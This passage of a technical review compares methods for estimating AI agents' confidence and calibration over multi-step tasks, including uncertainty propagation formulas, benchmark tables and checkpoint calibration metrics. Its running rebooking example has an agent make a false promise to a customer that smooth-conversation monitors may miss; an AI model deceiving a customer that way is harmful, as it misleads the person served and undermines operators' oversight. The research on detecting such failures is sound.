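| GPQA | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

ECE improved greatly on Humanity's Last Exam, but the ranking barely improved. The reported errors imply that the agent answered about a tenth of these questions correctly. Always forecasting 10% would give a Brier score of about 0.09, roughly the same as the trained estimator's 0.090. On this dataset, the estimator seems to have learned mainly that the agent usually fails. The gains on SimpleQA and GPQA are more meaningful because the ranking improved as well.

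The estimator doesn't always work well on datasets it wasn't trained on. When trained on SimpleQA, it worked slightly better on HotpotQA, another set of factual questions, than an estimator trained on HotpotQA itself. But on GPQA its ECE was 0.304, three times that of an estimator trained on GPQA. An estimator trained on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, had an ECE of 0.504 on Humanity's Last Exam.

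Zhang, Xiong and Wu also trained a general version of their estimator on seven datasets and tested it on GAIA, the general-assistant benchmark, without using any GAIA runs in training. It had a better ECE than an estimator trained on GAIA (0.118 against 0.142). The GAIA-trained estimator had the better Brier score (0.233 against 0.245) and AUROC (0.686 against 0.647), so training on GAIA runs still helped distinguish successful runs from failed ones.

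To use the method in customer service, a developer would need a model that provides token probabilities and probably at least a hundred graded conversations. The eight benchmarks that Zhang, Xiong and Wu used all require a final answer, and none includes a customer who replies. The estimator also uses data from the whole run, though the researchers suggest that the same features could be computed on an unfinished one. An operator would need this to stop a booking change in time.

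## How uncertainty passes from single steps to the whole trajectory

The obvious way to estimate the probability that a whole task will succeed is to multiply the agent's confidence values for all the steps. In the rebooking run, the eight values ranged from 0.70 to 0.98, with a mean of 0.91 and a product of 0.44. Multiplying assumes that steps fail independently and that one failure ruins the task. When steps are linked, the product can be wrong even if the confidence at every step is perfectly calibrated.

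### Why calibrated steps are not enough

Lin and colleagues show that multiplying calibrated step confidences can give a miscalibrated confidence for the whole task. In their example, an agent must get two steps right, and one fair coin decides both outcomes. If both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails, each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 at each step is perfectly calibrated. The product is 1/4, but the agent completes the task half the time. If step 1 instead succeeds only on heads and step 2 only on tails, the step confidences are still perfectly calibrated and their product is still 1/4, but the agent never completes the task.

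The step confidences are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only those numbers can be right for both. It also needs to include how strongly the outcomes are linked. If the steps succeed with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their outcomes have correlation $\rho$, then

$$P(\text{both succeed})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Two steps that each succeed 90% of the time, with a correlation of 0.5, both succeed with probability 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.855. Whatever the correlation, this probability lies between 0.80 and 0.90, so for two steps this reliable, the product of 0.81 is off by at most 0.09.

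The formula holds each step's overall success rate fixed, so if failures cluster in the same runs, more runs have no failures at all. A positive correlation therefore makes success more likely, even though the correlation often arises because one mistake leads to another.

The coin example uses local-goal labels. If it used survival labels, which record whether success is still possible, their product would equal the final outcome. The formulas in this part also assume that an agent can't repair a failed step.

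### An exact product and a bound on the error

Multiplication is exact if each factor is the probability that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps did. Write $q_t$ for that probability and $R$ for the probability that the whole task succeeds:

$$R=\prod_{t=1}^{T}q_t,\qquad q_t=P(\text{step } t \text{ right}\mid \text{steps } 1,\dots,t-1 \text{ right}).$$

In the example with two steps at 0.9, step 2 succeeds in 90% of all runs but in 95% of the runs where step 1 succeeded, so the probability that both steps succeed is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855.

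These conditional probabilities are hard to estimate because only runs with no earlier mistake provide evidence about $q_t$. If each step independently has a 90% chance of success, only about 27 of 200 runs reach step 20 without a mistake.

Lin and colleagues also derive a limit on how wrong the simple product can be. Let $p_k$ be the overall success rate of step $k$, $R_{k-1}$ the probability that all earlier steps were right, and $\rho_k$ the correlation between step $k$ being right and all earlier steps being right. Then

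$$\Bigl|R-\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_t\Bigr|\le\sum_{k=2}^{T}|q_k-p_k|,\qquad q_k-p_k=\rho_k\sqrt{\frac{(1-R_{k-1})\,p_k(1-p_k)}{R_{k-1}}}.$$

For the two-step example, the bound is 0.05 and the actual error is 0.045. The bound becomes much looser for long runs because its denominator contains $R_{k-1}$, which shrinks as flawless runs become rare. Take 20 steps that each succeed 90% of the time, with $\rho_k=0.1$ throughout. The simple product is 0.12 and the true probability of success is 0.24, so even this weak correlation doubles the chance of success. The error is 0.12, but the bound is 0.63. In a representative 20-step case that Lin and colleagues give, the bound exceeds 1 once the correlations reach about 0.13, which makes it uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

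All this concerns average success rates, but an operator would multiply the confidences an agent reported in one run, and calibration at each step ties those confidences to success rates only on average. The product can be wrong because the confidences are wrong or because the steps are correlated, and the two errors can partly cancel. If the correlation is positive, it makes the product too low, so an operator whose product is far too high should first look for problems in the reported confidences.

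### How strongly steps are linked in practice

Lin and colleagues found few direct measurements of these links, so they made their own. They used ALFWorld's simulated household tasks, where each action depends on what the agent has already done and seen, and the software provides exact step labels. The correlation between a step succeeding and all earlier steps succeeding was positive for both models tested, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. They measured it within games, which should reduce the chance that it only reflects some games being harder than others. Beyond the first few steps, the simple product was always too low, but the error stayed within the bound.

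They also tested chains of questions under four conditions and found a small positive correlation in one, where the model answered the whole chain within a shared context. The interval barely excluded zero, and they didn't correct for testing four conditions. They treat the result as a hypothesis about reused reasoning, which seems right. The ALFWorld evidence is stronger, but it comes from two models and one kind of task. A customer might weaken the link between steps by noticing a mistake and correcting the agent, or strengthen it by going along with a false statement.

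Lin and colleagues suggest that, with enough labelled runs, it may be better to fit an estimator of overall success directly. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) provides some support for this. It compares recalibrated token probabilities with Holistic Trajectory Calibration, the method described earlier that learns from how confidence changes over a run. The trajectory method was substantially better in most settings. Estimators that used the model's internal representations, the numbers it computes before choosing its words, had the best AUROC and Brier score in all nine settings, but most companies that rent a model can't access those representations.

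### Adding up the uncertainty of a conversation

The product rule considers only whether steps are right. Oh and colleagues instead add up how unpredictable each part of the conversation is. As before, $A_i$ and $O_i$ are the action and observation at step $i$. $E_i$ is the state of the environment, $E_0$ is the task specification and $O_0$ is the customer's first message. The total is

$$U_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{U(E_0,O_0)}_{\text{task and query}}+\sum_{i=1}^{T}\Bigl[\underbrace{U(A_i\mid E_{i-1},O_{i-1})}_{\text{action}}+\underbrace{U(O_i\mid A_i,E_i)}_{\text{observation}}\Bigr].$$

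If $U$ is entropy or negative log probability, this sum is exact. Most existing methods keep only part of it. Question-answering methods usually keep the uncertainty of a single answer, and multi-step reasoning methods keep the action terms and take their sum, maximum or weighted average. Oh and colleagues want the total to be lower, on average, for successful runs than for failed ones.

The observation terms are hard to estimate, because the agent has no direct access to the process that produces the customer's replies.

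As described earlier, the agent model's probabilities for the customer's words are a poor substitute for the simulated customer's own on τ²-bench. Part of the mismatch is expected, because the simulated customer has instructions that the agent can't see. When Oh and colleagues prompted a separate model to act as an impartial observer and predict the next message or tool result, its probabilities were closer to the simulated customer's in many cases. They compared distributions of averages over whole runs, so a close match doesn't show that the observer's probabilities identify which individual replies were surprising.

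### Why a question should lower uncertainty

Suppose a customer asks for a "later" flight, which could equally well mean this evening or tomorrow. A careful agent asks which, and the customer's answer resolves the ambiguity but adds one bit to the total uncertainty, because both answers were equally likely. A careless agent is certain the customer means this evening, so it searches for evening flights without asking and adds nothing. When uncertainty is summed over steps, the careless run therefore has a lower total and appears more certain, even though it has a 50% chance of serving the wrong request.

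The sum correctly measures how unpredictable the conversation was, but the operator wants to know how unsure the agent still is about what to do. If $G$ is the customer's goal and $O$ is the reply to a question, the expected reduction in uncertainty is the mutual information

$$I(G;O)=H(G)-H(G\mid O)\ge 0.$$

Here the question reduces the uncertainty about the goal from one bit to zero. A look-up works the same way when the missing fact is in a database. A single reply can still increase uncertainty, for example if a record contradicts what the customer said, but new information can't increase it on average.

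Averaging uncertainty over steps misses this, because it treats a question, a look-up and a cancellation alike. That may help explain why average uncertainty didn't usefully separate successes from failures in the τ²-bench pilot described earlier. In Oh and colleagues' plots for GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5, the two groups' averages differed little compared with the variation among runs, both during the task and at the end.

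The plots are limited evidence about individual runs. Oh and colleagues ran each task only once, and Kimi-K2.5's failure curve for telecom averages only about four runs. Rescaling runs to the same length can also blur a brief spike in uncertainty, because the critical step may come early in one run and late in another.

To account for what the agent learns, Oh and colleagues propose a rule that lets some steps subtract from the total:

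$$\text{contribution of step } i=\begin{cases}-I(O_i;O_0\mid E_i\setminus O_0) & \text{if the action gathers information and is grounded}\\ U(A_i\mid E_{i-1},O_{i-1})+U(O_i\mid A_i,E_i) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The subtracted amount is the information the reply provides about the customer's original request, given the rest of the conversation. An action is grounded if it is consistent with the policy and its facts come from the conversation or the records. Questions and look-ups can reduce the total, while private reasoning, changes to the database and final answers add to it.

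In the rebooking run, steps 1 to 3 would reduce the total because the agent asks for details and looks things up. Step 4 also invites a reply, but it contains a false promise, so it should add to the total. The rule therefore needs a classifier that recognises the false promise, and that classifier would find the error without any calculation of uncertainty. Mutual information is also hard to estimate for text. Oh and colleagues offer the rule as an untested prototype.

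### Four methods that carry uncertainty forward

Several other methods estimate how uncertainty at one step affects the rest of the trajectory. They differ mainly in how they determine which earlier steps matter.

#### SAUP

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, give each step a weight and combine the results with a root mean square:

$$U_{\text{run}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W_iU_i)^2}$$

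Here $U_i$ is a token-based uncertainty for step $i$. The weight $W_i$ grows if the run has drifted from the original question or if the reply doesn't fit the action. Squaring gives large values more influence than they have in an ordinary average.

The rebooking run illustrates this if each step's uncertainty is one minus its stated confidence. With equal weights, the root mean square is 0.13, lower than the 0.15 of a successful run with steady confidence of 0.85. Doubling the weight of step 4, where the agent made the false promise, raises the root mean square to 0.22 and correctly ranks the rebooking run as more uncertain than the successful one. But SAUP might not increase that weight, because the customer accepted the offer and the reply fitted the action perfectly.

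The main version uses a hidden Markov model, which infers an unseen state from a series of measurements. It estimates whether the agent is on track, somewhat off track or far off track. People must label training runs with these states, which Zhao and colleagues acknowledge is slow and costly.

SAUP was tested on three question-answering datasets. On StrategyQA, with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, its AUROC was 0.783, compared with 0.629 for an unweighted root mean square and 0.610 for the best single-step method. On HotpotQA, with GPT-4o, SAUP scored 0.778, slightly below the 0.785 of an unweighted geometric mean. The weights clearly helped on some tasks, but an unweighted average can do as well on others.

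#### UProp

*UProp* (Duan, Diffenderfer et al., 2025) divides the uncertainty of a decision into a part that remains once the earlier decisions are known and a part inherited from them. Suppose an agent has an even chance of misreading a fare class, but always knows what to do once it has read it. Its next action then has one bit of uncertainty, all inherited. A method that measures only the uncertainty of the next action given what the agent has read would find none.

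Calculating exactly how much uncertainty a step inherits from earlier ones would mean exploring every path the agent could have taken. UProp estimates this by sampling complete runs and drawing several alternative decisions at each step. The more these alternatives differ from the decision the agent took, the more uncertainty later steps inherit.

In tests with five models, UProp had a mean AUROC of 0.771 on Linux operating system tasks, compared with 0.748 for the best baseline. On StrategyQA, the figures were 0.628 and 0.593. Removing the inherited part of the uncertainty lowered AUROC on the Linux tasks by 4.4 to 6.7 points, so this part contributes useful information.

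UProp's default settings use ten complete runs with ten sampled decisions at each step, or about 800 decisions for an eight-step task. Duan and colleagues assume that the agent's decisions fully determine the replies it receives, which isn't true when the replies come from customers. UProp compares decisions by their text, so two cancellation calls for different bookings can look almost identical.

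#### TRACER

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, designed their method for conversations in which both the agent and the customer can act. They argue that a few critical moments cause most failures, so averaging hides them. The risk at step $t$ is the largest of four signals:

$$r_t=\max\bigl(U_t,\ \alpha D_{\text{repeat}},\ \beta D_{\text{tool}},\ \gamma D_{\text{user}}\bigr)$$

$U_t$ measures how improbable the informative words were. The other signals measure whether the agent is repeating itself, whether a tool's result fits the call, and whether the customer's reply fits the agent's last message. TRACER then combines the average of the riskiest steps with the single highest risk.

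This method should detect loops and confused exchanges, but it may miss a failure in a conversation that goes smoothly. In the rebooking run, the agent never repeats itself, the tools return what it requests, and the customer is happy with every reply. TRACER also leaves out purely numeric tokens when it calculates $U_t$, so the score would not reflect an agent's uncertainty about which order number to cancel.

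Tayebati and colleagues prove that their score can give an upper bound on the probability of failure, but the proof assumes that the chance of a critical error at each step is at most a fixed multiple of $r_t$. A confident, smooth mistake could violate this assumption.

#### RUPA

Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Sequence to Structure*, treat a run as a network of linked events, in a method called RUPA. A step can be linked to the previous event, the latest instruction, an earlier action that it repeats or continues, or an error message that it responds to. With the default settings, its risk is

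$$R_t=U_t+0.7\,G_t+0.3\,m_t,$$

where $U_t$ is the step's own uncertainty, $G_t$ is a weighted average of the risk at linked earlier events, adjusted for how well the step matches the goal, and $m_t$ is an average of all earlier risk that favours recent steps. Links also weaken with age. One that reaches back three steps counts for 64% as much as an otherwise equal link to the previous step.

This would suit the rebooking run, because the doubt at step 4 would still raise the risk of submitting the change at step 7. But the added risk would remain even if the agent had reread the fare rules and resolved the doubt. None of the four methods has a term that subtracts uncertainty after a useful question or look-up.

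Ma and colleagues found that replacing the links with random ones lowered MiniMax-M2.7's mean AUROC across three benchmarks from 0.718 to 0.681. In another experiment, agents sampled several possible actions at each step and took the one with the lowest risk. This raised Qwen3.5-27B's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, from 10.5% with random choice to 21.3%.

### Conflicting results on τ²-bench

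Tayebati and colleagues tested TRACER on all three τ²-bench domains with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini. The next table gives the mean AUROC over the three models. Semantic entropy measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning.

| Domain | Stated confidence | Semantic entropy | SAUP | TRACER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Retail | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
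| Telecom | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

TRACER had the highest AUROC in all nine combinations of model and domain. Its largest relative gain over the best baseline was 37.1%, for GPT-4.1-mini in the airline domain, where its AUROC was 0.742 and the baseline's was 0.541.

The results don't show how much of this comes from the length of the run. TRACER's scores on the airline tasks, 0.73 to 0.74, fall within the range that Bouchard and Chauhan found for step count alone on the same tasks. The models were different, so the comparison is rough, but step count should have been one of the baselines.

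Tayebati and colleagues also report that, with Gemini 2.5 Pro on retail, TRACER crossed its warning threshold within the first 20% of the run in 97.3% of failed tasks. That figure doesn't account for false alarms, which matter just as much to an operator. TRACER's AUROC in the same setting was 0.673. If the warnings ranked runs no better than that, a threshold that caught 97.3% of failures would also flag at least 31% of successes.

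Ma and colleagues later compared all four methods on τ²-bench with six open-weight models. The AUROC results look quite different.

| Model | Sequence probability | SAUP | TRACER | UProp | RUPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.547 | 0.630 | 0.634 | 0.628 | 0.677 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.644 | 0.651 | 0.647 | 0.612 | 0.670 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.701 | 0.731 | 0.720 | 0.718 | 0.756 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.827 | 0.833 | 0.763 | 0.887 | 0.877 |
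| gpt-oss-120b | 0.488 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.716 | 0.577 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.683 | 0.626 | 0.677 | 0.625 | 0.728 |
| Mean | 0.648 | 0.664 | 0.662 | 0.698 | 0.714 |

TRACER's large lead over SAUP has disappeared, and both barely beat sequence probability. RUPA has the best mean, but UProp beats it for two models, by a wide margin for gpt-oss-120b. Each new method does best in the paper that introduces it, which is common when researchers have tuned their own method more carefully than its rivals. TRACER's five adjustable parameters were tuned on held-out τ²-bench runs.

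"SAUP" may also mean something different in each test. The original method needs a separate record of the agent's reasoning, and its learned weights need human labels for whether the agent is on track. Bouchard and Chauhan had neither, so they tested what they call SAUP-inspired controls, which they caution are not a faithful reproduction of SAUP. They calculated distances with a general-purpose sentence encoder instead of the question-answering model that Zhao and colleagues used, and rescaled the weights within each run so that longer runs wouldn't automatically get higher scores. Poor scores for these controls can't be compared directly with TRACER's gains, since the agents, inputs and tuning also differ.

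All four papers test how well a score ranks runs, not whether it is calibrated. A TRACER risk of 0.6, for example, doesn't mean a 60% chance of failure. To use any of these scores as a confidence, an operator would have to fit a curve from scores to outcomes on graded runs, then check the resulting probabilities on new runs.

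## Measuring calibration at checkpoints along a trajectory

Anyone who checks an agent's probabilities against new runs has to decide when in the run to read them. The simplest method avoids this decision by reducing each run to a single number.

### One confidence per run

Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, asked agents for a confidence with every action, then combined the confidences from each run $\tau$ into one value, $C(\tau)$. They tried the last confidence, the mean and the minimum. Their Trajectory ECE is ordinary ECE with one prediction per run, where $N$ is the number of runs:

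$$\text{T-ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{success rate in }B_m-\text{mean }C(\tau)\text{ in }B_m\bigr|$$

The experiments ran agents on 140 episodes each of ALFWorld (household tasks) and WebShop (simulated shopping). Four of the methods already existed. ReAct alternates reasoning and action, Reflexion retries a task with notes on its earlier failures, self-reflection reviews every action, and CoT-SC samples several actions and takes the most common. Two methods are new. "Memory" keeps past confidences and the reasons for them in the agent's context, and "reflection" makes the agent reconsider low-confidence actions. Each table cell gives Trajectory ECE, then the Brier score.

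| Method | ALFWorld, last | ALFWorld, mean | ALFWorld, minimum | WebShop, last | WebShop, mean | WebShop, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0.306 / 0.258 | 0.286 / 0.272 | 0.255 / 0.236 | 0.335 / 0.288 | 0.342 / 0.305 | 0.329 / 0.298 |
| Reflexion | 0.279 / 0.237 | 0.234 / 0.264 | 0.199 / 0.219 | 0.352 / 0.275 | 0.334 / 0.296 | 0.272 / 0.284 |
| Self-reflection | 0.264 / 0.227 | 0.223 / 0.254 | 0.185 / 0.218 | 0.310 / 0.278 | 0.295 / 0.288 | 0.298 / 0.276 |
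| CoT-SC | 0.185 / 0.224 | 0.177 / 0.215 | 0.178 / 0.206 | 0.225 / 0.263 | 0.269 / 0.253 | 0.242 / 0.250 |
| Memory | 0.109 / 0.220 | 0.160 / 0.222 | 0.104 / 0.217 | 0.185 / 0.245 | 0.221 / 0.228 | 0.138 / 0.268 |
| Reflection | 0.205 / 0.202 | 0.207 / 0.205 | 0.131 / 0.191 | 0.209 / 0.231 | 0.242 / 0.222 | 0.262 / 0.248 |
| Memory and reflection | 0.174 / 0.218 | 0.162 / 0.198 | 0.093 / 0.176 | 0.188 / 0.242 | 0.215 / 0.236 | 0.210 / 0.235 |

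Which agent looks best calibrated depends on how the evaluator combines the confidences. On ALFWorld, memory alone has the lowest ECE when the evaluator uses the last confidence, while the combined method has the lowest when the evaluator uses the minimum. With 140 runs, gaps as small as 0.160 versus 0.162 are not meaningful.

Part of the improvement may come from a higher success rate rather than better confidence estimates. The combined method raised the ALFWorld success rate from ReAct's 63.6% to 74.3%. For an agent that always reported a confidence of 0.95, that increase alone would lower ECE from 0.31 to 0.21.

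The Brier scores are also worse than they look. A constant forecast equal to ReAct's ALFWorld success rate would score 0.232, better than all three of ReAct's scores there. Yet ReAct's last confidence ranked runs very well, with an AUROC of 0.913. Its confidences were probably too high and too close together, which an operator could correct by rescaling them.

None of this tests a forecast made partway through a task, because each method scores a run only once, after it has ended.

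### Scoring every checkpoint

Lin and colleagues propose the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE). At checkpoint $t$, the agent gives a forecast $\hat R(h_t)$ that the task will eventually succeed, based on the history $h_t$. The evaluator pairs each forecast with the final outcome $Y$ of its run, then puts the forecasts from all checkpoints of all runs into the same set of bins:

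$$\text{TC-ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\,\overline{Y}_m-\overline{R}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of forecasts, $n_m$ is the number in bin $m$, and $\overline{Y}_m$ and $\overline{R}_m$ are the mean outcome and mean forecast in that bin. The calculation needs only the forecasts and the benchmark's final grades, not step labels. It works for any source of forecasts, including a trained estimator like the one Zhang, Xiong and Wu built. The evaluator must choose the checkpoints by a rule that doesn't depend on the forecasts, such as taking every step.

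Pooling forecasts from different checkpoints can hide large calibration errors. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and forecasts a 0.6 probability of success for each at step 1, then again at step 10 if the run is still going. Fifty runs succeed before step 10, and 20 of the remaining 50 succeed later. The pooled forecasts look perfectly calibrated, since 90 of the 150 come from runs that succeeded. But the actual success rate is 70% for the step 1 forecasts and 40% for the step 10 forecasts.

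| Checkpoint | Forecasts | Mean forecast | Success rate | Forecast minus success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| Step 10 | 50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.20 |
| Both together | 150 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

TC-ECE is zero because the agent's underconfidence early in the trajectory exactly cancels its overconfidence later. But an operator who trusts the forecast of 0.6 at step 10 will still be wrong by 20 percentage points. The agent gave the same forecast at both checkpoints and didn't account for the easy tasks finishing first, so that the hard ones remained.

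Long runs count for more in TC-ECE because they have more checkpoints. Lin and colleagues therefore also report a version that gives every run the same total weight. In this example, this version equals 0.10, which shows that there is a problem but not where it is.

### Separating the errors by step

Lin and colleagues define a forecast as calibrated over a trajectory only if it is calibrated at every step index separately. To get closer to that standard, an evaluator can compute ECE for each step and report both the average and the highest value, which are 0.15 and 0.20 in the example. The highest value is never smaller than the pooled ECE, because pooling can cancel out errors from different steps.

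The calibration error at the worst step can be large by chance. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster always predicts 0.5, the observed success rate in a group of $n$ runs will differ from 0.5 by about $0.4/\sqrt{n}$ on average, which is 0.02 for 300 runs but 0.10 for 15. Few runs last until the late steps, so the worst step will often be a late one even for this forecaster.

The remedy is to simulate a forecaster that is calibrated at every step. The evaluator gives it the same checkpoints and bins as the agent, repeats the simulation many times and records the ratio of the worst step's error to the pooled error. In 20,000 simulations based on their first experiment, Lin and colleagues found a median ratio of 2.2, with 95% of ratios between 1.13 and 5.02. A ratio of 2 is therefore not evidence against an agent.

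The signed gap is more useful for finding drift. For step $t$, it is

$$g(t)=\text{mean forecast at step }t-\text{success rate of the runs that reach step }t,$$

so a positive value means overconfidence. It shows the direction of the error, and because chance errors in either direction average out, it needs fewer runs than ECE does. Its weakness is that it compares only averages, so a forecaster that gives every run the success rate for its step has a signed gap of zero throughout. The signed gap therefore needs to appear alongside the Brier score and AUROC.

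### A baseline that only counts steps

Lin and colleagues compare every forecast with a step-index baseline, a logistic regression that predicts success from the number of steps taken so far. A live monitor could compute this baseline without querying the agent, so the agent's confidence adds little if it predicts success no better.

The baseline must not use the run's final length, because a monitor doesn't know it while the agent is working and it often reveals the outcome. In the first experiment, runs that ended after exactly three steps succeeded 77% of the time, while those that reached the six-step limit succeeded 13% of the time. Adding the final length raised the baseline's AUROC from 0.562 to 0.645. In one of the longer experiments, failing runs tended to continue until they hit the step limit, so adding the final length lowered the baseline's Brier score of 0.168 by 0.165 on average,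 leaving almost no error.

The same problem affects graphs that show calibration by percentage of the run completed. In the first experiment, the agent was underconfident at step 1 but looked overconfident in the first quarter of the run. Runs have so few steps that only the long ones have a checkpoint in their first quarter, and long runs mostly fail.

### HotpotQA

In the first experiment, Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 factual questions from HotpotQA. It could search for an article or submit an answer, with a limit of six steps. At every step, it stated the probability that its final answer would be right, which produced 954 checkpoints. It answered 65.7% of the questions correctly.

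The results by step look quite different from the moderate-sounding TC-ECE of 0.125. The last column shows the gap after isotonic recalibration, which fits a non-decreasing curve from the agent's forecasts to the observed success rates.

| Step | Runs | Mean forecast | Success rate | Signed gap | Gap after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0.49 | 0.66 | −0.17 | −0.07 |
| 2 | 299 | 0.63 | 0.66 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
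| 3 | 256 | 0.84 | 0.68 | +0.16 | +0.01 |
| 4 | 55 | 0.62 | 0.35 | +0.28 | +0.26 |
| 5 | 29 | 0.56 | 0.28 | +0.28 | +0.32 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.45 | 0.13 | +0.32 | +0.41 |

The agent lowered its forecasts after step 3, when most of the easier questions were finished, but not nearly enough. The signed gap rose by 0.38 from the first two steps to the last three, with a 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.51. Lin and colleagues resampled whole runs to get this interval because checkpoints from the same run share an outcome.

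The worst-step error would not have revealed this drift. It was 2.3 times the pooled error, a typical ratio for the simulated reference forecaster. It also excluded steps 5 and 6, where the gaps were largest, because fewer than 30 runs reached them.

Recalibration cut TC-ECE to 0.028, which looks nearly perfect, but it barely changed the gap at step 4 and widened the gaps at steps 5 and 6. A single curve for all steps adjusts a forecast of 0.6 in the same way at step 2 and step 4. An operator who checked only the pooled score would trust the forecasts most where they were least reliable. This time the worst-step error revealed the problem, since it was 9.3 times the pooled error.

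Fitting such a curve takes little data. With 25 graded runs, recalibration improved TC-ECE in about three-quarters of the resampled comparisons, and with 200 it almost always did. More graded runs did not improve the ranking.

Stated confidence had a higher AUROC than the step-index baseline (0.591 against 0.562) but a worse Brier score (0.251 against 0.228). Neither difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The agent's raw forecasts also scored worse than always forecasting the overall success rate across checkpoints, about 63%, which would have given a Brier score of 0.234.

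Lin and colleagues then gave the same questions to Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model. It answered 71.7% correctly but was worse calibrated, with a TC-ECE of 0.248. It was overconfident at every step, by 0.25 early in its runs and 0.61 late, though the late figure comes from only 13 checkpoints. Its runs were short and similar in length, averaging 2.7 steps, so the step-index baseline did no better than guessing. The model's stated confidence ranked runs clearly better than that baseline but had a TC-ECE more than 0.2 higher.

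### ALFWorld

HotpotQA runs are too short to be very informative about long tasks. In ALFWorld, Lin and colleagues allowed up to 50 steps. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 33.5 steps over 512 episodes and succeeded in 51%. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 38.3 steps over 416 episodes and succeeded in 32%. Another 96 Llama episodes are missing because the software that labels steps sometimes stalled, which may have removed some unusual cases.

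Both models became much more overconfident as the runs went on. Between the first ten and last ten steps, Qwen's signed gap rose from −0.12 to +0.42 and Llama's from +0.30 to +0.83. Episodes still unfinished at step 41 have at most ten steps left, so part of this late overconfidence may come from the models failing to account for the step limit.

The next table compares stated confidence with the step-index baseline.

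| Run | Forecast | TC-ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | Stated confidence | 0.125 | 0.251 | 0.591 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | Step index | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.562 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | Stated confidence | 0.209 | 0.300 | 0.533 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | Step index | 0.021 | 0.168 | 0.755 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | Stated confidence | 0.650 | 0.595 | 0.293 |
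| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | Step index | 0.009 | 0.089 | 0.768 |

On ALFWorld, forecasts based on step count beat the agent's own forecasts on every measure, and these differences held after the correction. Llama's AUROC was 0.293, so its higher forecasts tended to go with failure. Recalibration reduced its TC-ECE to almost zero, but only by making the forecasts nearly constant at 11%, the success rate across all checkpoints. With an AUROC of 0.498, the recalibrated forecasts were useless for telling success from failure, but they would have ranked first if only calibration error had been reported.

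The agents also stated their confidence in each action, and here they were underconfident. Qwen's confidence was too low at all 50 steps, by 0.23 early and 0.31 late. An agent can therefore be underconfident about its actions while being overconfident about the task, so an evaluator has to check the two separately.

The agents had low average confidence in their actions, but both models gave their first error a confidence of about 0.85. Lin and colleagues counted a step as an error if, according to a planning program, it moved the agent further from the goal. On average, the first error came 35% of the way through the episode for Qwen and 20% for Llama. The agent later made up the lost ground in roughly six in ten episodes with an error, but only 10% of Qwen's and 8% of Llama's succeeded, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the steps spent undoing the damage. Episodes with errors may also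 have been harder to begin with, but the result suggests that a checkpoint halfway through a task can already be too late.

### Agents that drift the other way

Lin and colleagues found late overconfidence in all four of their runs, but on programming tasks, Kaddour and colleagues found that overconfidence shrank during the attempt. The figures are signed gaps at three points.

| Model | 25% of the run | 50% | 75% |
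|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | +0.32 | +0.28 | +0.12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.65 | +0.58 | +0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.31 | +0.10 | −0.10 |

Kaddour and colleagues placed checkpoints at fractions of the final length, so every run reached every checkpoint, the success rate stayed the same, and only the forecasts could change the gap. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the success rate of the remaining runs fell too. The programming forecasts also came from a second agent, which may have been more cautious.

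*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found instead that several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks. The direction of drift seems to depend on the model, the task and how the evaluator asks for confidence estimates, so an operator can't correct for it without measuring it.

A stable signed gap can also hide an improvement. On web-research tasks, Li, Yu and colleagues found that final confidence was 15 points above the average for the first 70% of the run in correct runs, and 6 points below it in incorrect ones. If a third of runs succeed, as was roughly true on two of their three benchmarks, average confidence rises by only about one point. The signed gap would hardly change, even though the agent had become much better at recognising failure.

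Hathidara limited the influence of run length by scoring the first three steps separately. On those steps, four ways of training an ALFWorld agent to state its confidence raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.10. Training the agent only to write its confidence in the right format raised AUROC by 0.02, which could be chance.

### Confidence as a dialogue gathers information

A customer-service agent should usually become surer of what the customer wants as the conversation goes on. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models' confidence rises in this way as they get more information. It uses guessing games, in which a model tries to name a hidden object or city from a growing list of clues, and quiz questions whose clues become more specific. The model gives its best answer after every clue, and the evaluator grades that answer instead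 of a final outcome.

Their calibration measure, InfoECE, divides each dialogue into $B$ levels according to the share of clues revealed, then compares average accuracy with average confidence at each level:

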